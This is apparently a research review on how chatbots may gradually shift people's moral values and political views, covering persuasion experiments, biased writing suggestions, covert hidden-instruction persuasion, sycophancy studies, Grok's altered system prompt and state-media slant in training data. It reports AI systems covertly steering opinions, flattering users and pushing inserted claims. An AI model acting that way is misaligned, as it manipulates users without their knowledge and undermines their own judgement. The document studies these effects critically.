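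In a supplement, Teng and colleagues answer this by splitting the neutral ratings at 5 and comparing high ratings with high ones and low with low. Straight after the chat, the ratings that the chatbot targeted had changed, but neither the high nor the low neutral ratings had. This is good evidence that the immediate change was more than regression to the mean. It doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments caused the change, because thinking about nepotism for five minutes might soften a harsh rating without any persuasion.

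Teng and colleagues' answer is less convincing for the two-week result. By then the high neutral ratings had fallen too, which they attribute to regression to the mean. They reply that the persuaded ratings had stayed where the chatbot left them. But the gap between the persuaded ratings and equally high neutral ones had narrowed, so some of the lasting change would probably have happened anyway. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is pushing them and still like that person.

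Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by pushing two groups in different directions. They built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from total consequences. In their main study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

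In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better result overall, so rules and consequences point in opposite directions. In the other half, the harm is not worth it, so both ways of thinking reject the act. Comparing the two halves gives separate scores for outcome-based thinking (*U*) and rule-based thinking (*D*):

U = share rejected when both ways of thinking reject the act − share rejected when only the rule does

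D = share rejected when only the rule does ÷ (1 − U)

If someone rejects 9 of the 10 acts that are wrong under both ways of thinking, and 4 of the 10 that are wrong only under the rule, then *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This person cares about both outcomes and rules, which a count of "yes" answers would not show.

The two groups began with nearly identical scores. After the conversations, those who had talked to the rule-based version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and 0.53 higher two weeks later. The other group scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking after the conversations, and 0.73 higher two weeks later. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, because the groups started out similar. But people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so after two weeks some may have been recalling a conclusion they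 had reached with the model. Of the 160 people who signed up, 34 did not complete all three rounds.

In a second study, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about 11 new policies, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia, which the model had not discussed with them. People who had talked to the rule-based version thought more in terms of rules, and those who thought that way were less willing to vote for each policy. The outcome-based version had no such indirect effect. The study randomly assigned people to models but not to ways of moral thinking, so the link between moral thinking and policy views is only a correlation. If that link is causal, a model could affect votes on many issues without mentioning politics. Lyu and colleagues warn of "covert moral engineering" and ask who should choose a model's principles. They also describe the changes as deeply internalised,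 but answers to the same questions two weeks later are weak evidence for that.

### Biased writing suggestions

A writing assistant can influence its users' views even though most of them aren't asking for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

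*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased.

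The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but the attitudes of both groups still shifted. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American. This is a problem for any policy that relies on disclosure, because we usually assume that people who know about an influence can resist it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how AI might shift attitudes, though its study of people writing with AI was not designed to establish causes. Writers attended to the AI's suggestions while they were still forming ideas, and the suggestions affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next. When writers reworked a suggestion in their own words, the AI's framing became mixed with their reasoning and experience. This might also explain why warnings fail, since a warning can help someone reject a claim but can't easily bring back the thought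 they would have had without the suggestion.

An AI system can influence how people treat each other without promoting a position. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair the relationship. The replies also made people trust and depend on the AI more. A developer that trains a model to please its users might unintentionally make them less willing to apologise, and they would probably like the product better.

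### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the political experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. This seldom happens in everyday use. An Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 found that only about 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues. A common fear is that a company could still quietly instruct its model to promote a view, and the behaviour of the chatbot Grok in May 2025 seemed to bear this out. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such instructions would work.

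The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. The first group, of 1,106 people, used an ordinary chatbot. The second, of 632, used the same chatbot but also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The third, of 1,422, used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's earlier view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

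The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants in all groups for each week with at least ten conversations.

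Even so, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

The covert group moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 64th.

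| | Covert, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers measured attitudes | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
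| Rise in "trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in "felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The covert effect did not build up over time. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys and detected no difference between the covert group and the others in any of them. The weekly estimates fluctuated between −0.020 and 0.023 SD.

Rare exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. Being in the covert group raised the share of people for whom the chatbot argued its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on the rest, the effect on those it reached was

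0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had about 2.4 times as many conversations containing a persuasion attempt as people with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. A sentence or two of persuasion in an answer about something else seems to have very little effect.

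The effect may also have faded between mentions, which would help explain why it did not accumulate. It was 0.10 SD among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, compared with 0.06 SD among those who had one within the last week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference is only weak evidence of fading.

Fading also makes the comparison with the open conversation somewhat unfair. Velez and colleagues measured the 0.36 within minutes of the conversation and cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so we don't know how much lasted. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, about 0.14 would be left after a month, roughly four times the covert effect rather than ten. The same caution applies when comparing chatbots with state campaigns. One conversation about basic income moved people's views more than China's new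 politics textbooks moved students' views of democracy, but the textbooks' effect was still there after the students had left school.

A side test suggests that hiding the aim was not the main obstacle. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version argued that social media is good for mental health and was told never to reveal its leaning, while the other gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, so covert persuasion worked moderately well once people were discussing the subject. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 up to the eighth week, and was 0.03 by the ninth, too small to distinguish from zero. People did not use the slanted version again during those two months, so the test doesn't show what repeated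 slanted answers would do.

In the main experiment, some users noticed the covert persuasion, although it was mild. They were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for a company, because stronger persuasion would sway more people but be easier to notice. Noticing may also weaken the effect. In two other 2026 chatbot studies that the paper cites, people who perceived political bias, or had a short lesson about AI, were harder to persuade. By contrast, warnings about writing suggestions failed, perhaps because an argument is easier to recognise and reject than a suggested phrase.

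This is good evidence that a company can't move many voters on a policy just by adding a hidden instruction to argue for it now and then. The researchers made persuasion easier by picking an issue on which people were easy to move and adding features to create openings. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues note that an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election.

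We can learn much less from the experiment about a value that is present in every reply. People ask chatbots directly whether to move back home or pay for a parent's care, so a chatbot that treats duties to parents as optional doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring them up. The slant would be part of the advice they wanted, as it was in the social media test. Users might not leave either, since they may prefer a chatbot that tells them they owe less. The company faces its dilemma only when users dislike the influence, so the dilemma doesn't protect them from influence they enjoy.

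### Bias that grows with repetition

The effects of repeated exposure to an AI system can add up under some conditions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. When answers are inconsistent, a program can score better by favouring the more common one, so it exaggerates a slight bias in its training data.

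Other people then judged new sets of faces. On their own, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured how often people answered "sad" before seeing the program's answer. This rose from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers said that the program's answers came from a human, the bias grew by less, so people's beliefs about AI contributed to the effect.

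Glickman and Sharot found steady growth and Velez and colleagues found none, likely in part because their participants had different amounts of exposure. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the image program's answer 300 times in one session, and it leaned the same way throughout. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group had an average of 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which the chatbot argued its side. Another likely reason is that the participants were judging different things. Hardly anyone cares whether 12 faces looked slightly sad, and the right answer was hard to see, so it made sense to learn from a source that seemed competent. When the AI was accurate, people's judgements improved. Views about family or religion are more strongly reinforced, including by parents, friends and years of practice, and may be much harder to change.

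An AI system that gives advice every day would influence people far more often than Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, and on matters they care about far more than faces. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### The limits of short experiments

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers usually test AI systems for harms visible within one session, and so miss influence spread thinly across many. The controlled long-term studies they describe ran for three to twelve weeks and measured things such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how people change with the questionnaires psychologists already have about basic values. Longer studies have their own problems, because participants drop out and those who remain know that someone is recording their conversations.

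Small effects are also hard to detect. The invented chatbot moves its users' views on duty to parents by 0.02 SD. The main estimate in the basic-income experiment had a standard error of 0.018, so an experiment that precise would usually fail to detect such an effect. An 80% chance of detecting it would require a standard error of about 0.007. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, about 16,000 people would have to finish the experiment, instead of the 2,566 who did. Political experiments have recruited more people than that for a few minutes, but keeping them for several years would be far harder.

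Almost none of this research covers children, whom most state campaigns targeted. The participants in the political experiments were adults, and those in the Hong Kong study were 23 on average. Children have fewer settled views than adults, and some will use chatbots throughout the years when they form their views. Researchers could hardly justify randomly assigning schoolchildren to use a slanted chatbot until adulthood.

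These experiments also change one person at a time and leave everyone else unchanged. A participant who comes to think less of family duty goes home to relatives who still value it, and they may argue the person out of the new view. If the same chatbot advised the whole family, nobody would be left to do that. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, the experiments leave *q*, the share of people around someone who hold a value, unchanged, whereas a widely used model could shift it. The effect on a population could therefore be larger than the effect on an individual in an experiment, though it could also be smaller if people use models that lean in different directions.

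## What has been observed in AI systems already in use

In an experiment, researchers decide what a chatbot argues and who talks to it, but to study ordinary use they have to look for traces of AI in what people write, say and ask for. These traces come from far more people than any experiment could recruit, and some span several years. They are harder to interpret than experimental results because much else changed in the same years and most of them concern language rather than values.

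### Writing that grows more alike

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) examines whether writing became less varied after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It covers 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 summaries of computer science papers. It scores the complexity of each text and uses the variance of each month's scores to measure how widely the texts differed in complexity.

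Variance declined in all three collections after the release. In the science summaries, it was already falling but then fell faster. Changes in the share of text that a detection program classed as AI-written also helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and summaries, but not for the news articles.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Variance in the news articles dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT was released, when few local reporters could have been using it. The Reddit prediction was based on AI use up to 20 months earlier, but the data ended only two years after ChatGPT's release.

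The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21% to 50%, comes from a different test. The researchers took 1,000 stories and 1,000 summaries from before ChatGPT and had three models polish every one. Variance usually fell, though it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the summaries. The figure therefore describes what happens when a model rewrites everything, and not how far the world's writing has converged. It also sounds larger than it is, because variance is an average of squared distances. If variance falls by 50%, the typical distance from the average shrinks by

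1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29

or 29%. A 21% fall in variance shrinks it by only 11%.

The polished texts kept nearly all of their meaning but gave a different impression of their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess an author's age, politics, personality and moral concerns from the text. Rewriting made the guesses about six percentage points less accurate on average, and the new errors were systematic. The programs often mistook Republicans' texts for Democrats', and judged authors to be older, less empathetic and more concerned with morality than they were. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, adds that rewriting weakened the link between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, but not the link between valuing purity and using words about religion.

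This finding is far from showing that values have changed, since a Republican whose speech now reads like a Democrat's has not changed party. But it does show why drift is hard to detect in writing that models have edited.

Communication technologies were already making language more uniform before AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that language models go further because they act as "fluent co-reasoners", helping people work out and justify their views as well as record them. If that is right, people who come to write alike could also come to think alike, though the traces in Reddit stories don't show whether this has happened.

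### From chatbots into speech

People can paste a model's words into their writing without learning them, so unscripted speech is better evidence that they have absorbed something from the model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. They first had GPT models edit thousands of older texts to find which words the models added more often than people did, and "delve" ranked near the top.

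To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. This average had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, and not at all in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

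Yakura and colleagues also tested experimentally whether chatting alone could produce such a change. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, people describing new pictures aloud used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

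This is closer to a change in values than the Reddit result, because people spoke differently even when no model was helping them, and mostly did not notice. But "meticulous" and "mug" don't express a view of what is good or right. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential "associations and thinking patterns" might spread in the same way, but they can't tell from their data.

AI suggestions can change the content of people's writing as well as its style. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short pieces about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some writers, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "festival is christmas".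 Although this was a controlled experiment, the tool resembled the autocomplete in ordinary email programs. Nobody had instructed it to favour a side, unlike the assistants in the experiments on biased writing suggestions.

The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', and some Indians described their own food and festivals as if to an outsider. Indians took about half of their final text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans, but they had to correct the suggestions more often and each one saved them less effort. The tool adapted once a writer supplied some Indian context, so its influence worked as a default that people could override with a little extra work.

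The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their basic values. Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. They did not use it to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. Accepting "pizza" to finish a paid task probably doesn't change an Indian participant's preference for biryani.

### Moral advice in real conversations

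People also ask chatbots directly what is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, had AI models classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not express their values.

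A transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are, so the classifier rates how they reach a judgement. If a user spends ten messages working out how to help a friend in an abusive relationship, and the chatbot asks what matters to them and they come to their own conclusion, the rating should be "none", because the user is refining their values. The same rating should apply when a chatbot only agrees with a view the user already held. A user who is torn between art and engineering and is told that engineering is the responsible choice should be rated "moderate", even after a single question. The "severe" rating is for users who hand over their moral judgement altogether, for example by telling the chatbot that they trust its judgement on divorce, parenting and money more than their own.

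Like Ammann's test of legitimacy, this one depends on how people reach a view, not what the view is. The instructions also cover values introduced through the reasons for a recommendation. A chatbot that recommends a job because the user said they value stability is applying the user's values, but one that recommends it because the job pays more has introduced the idea that money should come first. The classifier may miss such premises, because one that appears in nearly every answer can look like common sense, and because the classifier was itself a version of Claude and may have shared any leanings it was meant to detect.

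Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgements. At 100 million conversations a day, a number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Potential value distortion typically arose when a user asked for a verdict on someone in their life and the chatbot called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic", which users rarely disputed.

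These figures measure the potential for harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that no such distortion occurred, because the method depended largely on users saying, in the same conversation, that they regretted what they had come to think. Someone who was happy with their changed values would have no regret to express. The researchers also had no confirmed example on which to test this part of the classifier.

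The study's checks on its main ratings were modest. One person rated 50 conversations on each of seven scales, and the classifier gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-step scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe". The study covered only one company's chatbot and could not track people across conversations.

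In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, which may be the most important finding for gradual influence. The share of these conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. So the risk in training a chatbot on users' approval seems to extend to how users make moral judgements.

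We can't tell from this evidence which way anyone's values moved. If a chatbot tells some users to leave their partners and others to stay, it may greatly affect individual lives without changing the population's average view of marriage.

### Steering by companies and states

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In the lecture *Gramsci's Nightmare*, the American media scholar Zuckerman (2025) reports that Grok told users it had been "instructed to accept" the claim as real. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation, and began publishing its prompts.

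The episode shows that a few lines of text can, within hours, change what a chatbot tells all its users. Nobody measured whether this changed what users believed, and the change was so clumsy that it may mostly have taught them to distrust Grok. Zuckerman describes another change, closer to values. Grok had named misinformation as humanity's most pressing problem, but after Musk objected, it named low fertility, one of his concerns. People could discover this only by asking the same question before and after.

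As with coercive state campaigns, the known cases are a biased sample. We know about Grok's instruction because it made Grok bring up South Africa when people had asked about something else. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

A state can influence a model's answers without ordering any developer to change them, because models learn from online text. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found many passages from China's state-coordinated news in a large public collection of training text. When they trained an open model further on such news, its answers about China's government became more favourable. Commercial models also answered the same political questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Censorship and patriotism could explain that difference, since they also shape what people write in Chinese, but the extra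 training shows that state media alone can make a model's answers more favourable.

State news is usually free to copy, while many independent newspapers charge readers and block AI companies. A government that controls its press may therefore influence models without planning to, which puts this case somewhere between steering and drift. The slant concerns attitudes to a government more than values, and the researchers measured it in the models' answers but did not measure whether readers adopted it.

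### Whose values the models carry

A model's answers reflect some set of values even when nobody tries to steer it. Researchers usually measure these values by giving the model questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family and authority since 1981, and checking whose answers the model's most resemble. Yan Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of real people there for at least 70% of countries. Zuckerman cites a similar study by Mohammad Atari, who found that models also describe the "average human" as more Western, educated and rich than most people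 are.

These tests are less precise than a map of countries suggests. In Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Google's 2022 model LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A person would probably give much the same answer each time. Johnson therefore averages over many wordings and compares the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, Google's model PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. So a model that seems Western on average can answer a single question quite differently.

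Companies have since replaced all of these models and now rely more on written principles to shape how a model answers moral questions. The tests are therefore better evidence of where a leaning can come from than of what today's chatbots would say.

Zuckerman builds a larger argument on this leaning, using the ideas of Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why Russia had a revolution while similar unrest in Italy ended in fascism. The answer he arrived at was *cultural hegemony*. Schools, newspapers and churches make the existing order seem like common sense, so anyone who wants to replace it must first do slow work on the culture. Zuckerman's argument runs roughly as follows:

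1. An unjust order lasts partly because cultural institutions make it seem natural.
2. Language models absorb the outlook of the people who wrote their training text, who are mostly from rich Western countries.
3. That outlook is very hard to remove from a model, even for its owner.
4. So as people come to rely on models, the models will entrench the outlook and make cultural change harder.

The evidence for the second step is good. In one widely used collection of training text, Zuckerman's personal blog was the 42,458th largest source out of millions. By contrast, Indonesian has some 200 million speakers, but Zuckerman estimates that it has too little text online to contribute much to a model. Models tend to fill such gaps with plausible text that doesn't indicate anything is missing. When a Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's asked ChatGPT for a story set in Srinagar, it gave generic details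 of a poor country that would have convinced an American but not a Kashmiri.

The third step is the weakest. Zuckerman argues that Musk's engineers must have tried and failed to retrain Grok, since they fell back on crude instructions, but he is guessing about what happened inside the company. Lyu and colleagues got two versions of one model to reason from opposite moral principles, and Chinese developers have to make their models pass a test of official values. If a model's outlook is fairly easy to change, the greater danger is that owners will choose what replaces the culture of the early internet, rather than that models will preserve it. Zuckerman worries about that too. The fourth step assumes that users absorb a model's outlook, but the lecture offers no direct evidence that they do.

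Zuckerman admits that the models' values are closer to his own than to Musk's, but he still objects to their dominance. His objection is consistent with judging an influence by more than whether one likes the result. He suggests building alternative models around sharply different values, which would provide rival sources like those that survived in some of the historical cases.

### Why cultures may resist

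New media have often failed to make the world more alike, despite predictions that they would. In the 1980s, Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz watched the American soap opera *Dallas* with groups of viewers from different backgrounds, mostly in Israel, and found that the viewers took quite different lessons from the same episode. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that values in 76 countries grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression, even as Hollywood and the internet spread across the world.

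People have also begun to avoid language that sounds AI-generated. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, when the word was becoming a well-known sign of AI writing. It then fell below the level they would have expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a general sample. This looks like a small backlash, with speakers dropping a word to show that they are speaking for themselves.

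The decline in the use of "delve" is limited evidence that people resist AI influence. OpenAI changed its models to use the word less, which may explain part of the decline, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed common. People can avoid only what they recognise, and an assumption about what children owe their parents is much harder to recognise than an unusual verb. Avoidance need not restore variety either, because if everyone drops the same words, their writing becomes alike in a new way. It can also be unfair to non-native speakers. As Yakura and colleagues point out, models help them write formal English, and they may now face suspicion for sounding like a model.

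The evidence from *Dallas* and the value surveys is stronger, but it predates chatbots. Viewers in Israel argued about the programme with relatives who had seen the same episode. A chatbot's advice is private and different for each person, so families and friends have less to argue about together.

### The missing study

No published study has linked the use of AI to a lasting change in a population's values.

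*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) predicts that repeated AI use will narrow the questions people ask and raise their confidence without giving them better evidence. It also predicts effects on people who never use AI, for instance when one family member becomes surer of a political claim and the others stop checking it. The paper is a framework and research agenda, so these are effects that studies could look for, not findings. If AI use does affect non-users in this way, comparing them with users would understate the effect.

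A convincing study would have to track the same people's values for years, record which models they used and what advice they received, and compare them with similar people who had less exposure to AI. Survey organisations already have questions about values, and AI companies have the conversations, but linking people's survey answers to their conversations would raise serious privacy problems. The seventh round of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, does provide a baseline, because it was largely complete before ChatGPT appeared.

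A comparison group is harder to find. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in April 2023, which could have served as a natural experiment, but the block lasted only about four weeks, too short to affect anyone's values. Countries where the main American chatbots are unavailable, such as China, differ from the rest in many other ways and have chatbots of their own.

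## Models of how small influences add up over decades

The oldest children born since ChatGPT's release have just turned four, so nobody can yet observe how growing up with AI affects a generation's values. For now, the only way to estimate how a small effect measured today could become a large one over decades is to state some assumptions and calculate what follows. The estimate is only as good as the assumptions, but the calculation shows which of them matter most.

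### A yearly pull and a counter-pull

Suppose people rate how much grown children owe their parents on a scale from 0 to 10. The population's average is 8, while the advice of a widely used chatbot reflects a 4. Each year, the chatbot closes a share *a* of the gap that is left. After *t* years, the remaining share of the original gap is

(1 − a)^t

If *a* is 0.02, the average falls by only 0.08 points in the first year. But after about 34 years it reaches 6, halfway to 4, and given enough time it would get arbitrarily close to 4.

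That last result is suspicious, because it would hold for any steady influence, including a long-running television series. Usually something pulls people back, such as their upbringing, their religion or their experience of caring for someone. Let *b* be the share of the distance back to the original value that these things close each year. The chatbot's pull weakens as people approach its view, and the counter-pull strengthens as they move away from their old one. The change stops when the two are equal, at

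a ÷ (a + b)

of the original gap. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.06, that is a quarter, so the average settles at 7.

| Years of use | Share of gap closed, no counter-pull | With b = 0.02 | With b = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 37.5% | 23.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

The three columns are identical after one year, so even a perfect year-long experiment that measured only the shift could not distinguish an influence that will stop at a quarter of the gap from one that will close nearly all of it. Researchers could learn more by ending the exposure and timing how fast people return to their old view, but the follow-ups so far have lasted weeks and concerned attitudes to single issues. The eight-week experiment on basic income found no build-up, which is consistent with either a strong counter-pull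 or a very weak influence.

### How firmly values spring back

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly give some idea of how strongly people tend to return to their earlier views. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses the General Social Survey, which asked three panels of American adults the same questions three times, about two years apart. If people durably change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only vary temporarily around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

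Of 536 combinations of question and panel, 71% fitted the model of settled views better, 16% fitted the model of durable change better, and the rest were inconclusive. Settled views were especially common on gender, civil liberties and trust in other people. Durable change was more common in behaviour such as going to church or to a bar. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, an earlier analysis of the same 183 questions, found weaker support for settled views.

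Values in the stricter sense also look fairly stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. The correlation between people's relative positions at the start and end of each period averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. However, this measure would miss the kind of change at issue here, because if all 270 had come to value tradition less by the same amount, their relative positions would not have changed.

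These studies suggest that *b* is large for adults, perhaps much larger than 0.06. If it were 0.5, the chatbot would close less than 4% of the gap. But the surveys mostly show that people recover from temporary influences, and a chatbot consulted daily for forty years is a lasting influence. Vaisey and Kiley also conclude that most of these views form before adulthood, so their results are little help in estimating *b* for a ten-year-old.

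The counter-pull may also be weaker for a whole population than for one person. Suppose that 0.04 of the 0.06 comes from friends and relatives, and only 0.02 from things that don't change, such as old books or a person's own memories. If only one person uses the chatbot, the full 0.06 pulls them back. If everyone uses it, their friends and relatives move too, so only the 0.02 still pulls towards the old value. The population then moves half of the way instead of a quarter.

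A counter-pull that stops change within one lifetime may only slow it over several, because children have no earlier value of their own to return to. If each generation starts where its parents ended and then closes a quarter of the remaining gap, 42% of the original gap is left after three generations.

### Ten thousand teachers or one model

Teachers have leanings too, and they influence children for years. Suppose that 10,000 teachers lean independently on what children owe their parents, some asking for more than most families do and others for less. The average of *k* independent leanings is typically 1/√*k* as large as a single one, so the national average would be only 1% as large as a typical teacher's leaning. If one model gave all the advice, the national average would equal that model's leaning. A pupil may be influenced as much by one teacher as by a chatbot, but the teachers'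 influences largely cancel out across the country.

Real teachers are less independent than this, since many attended the same colleges and use the same textbooks. If the correlation between any two leanings is *r*, the share that is left becomes

√(r + (1 − r)/k)

If the correlation between teachers' leanings is *r* = 0.1, the average leaning of even 10,000 teachers is still 32% as large as one teacher's typical leaning. France's school law of 1833 probably raised *r* by introducing approved textbooks and a teachers' college for every department. A centralised school system can therefore act almost like a single source. Competing AI companies could act more like separate sources, but only if their models really differ. The average leaning of five independent models would be 45% as large as one model's typical leaning, compared with 92% for five models with a correlation of 0.8.

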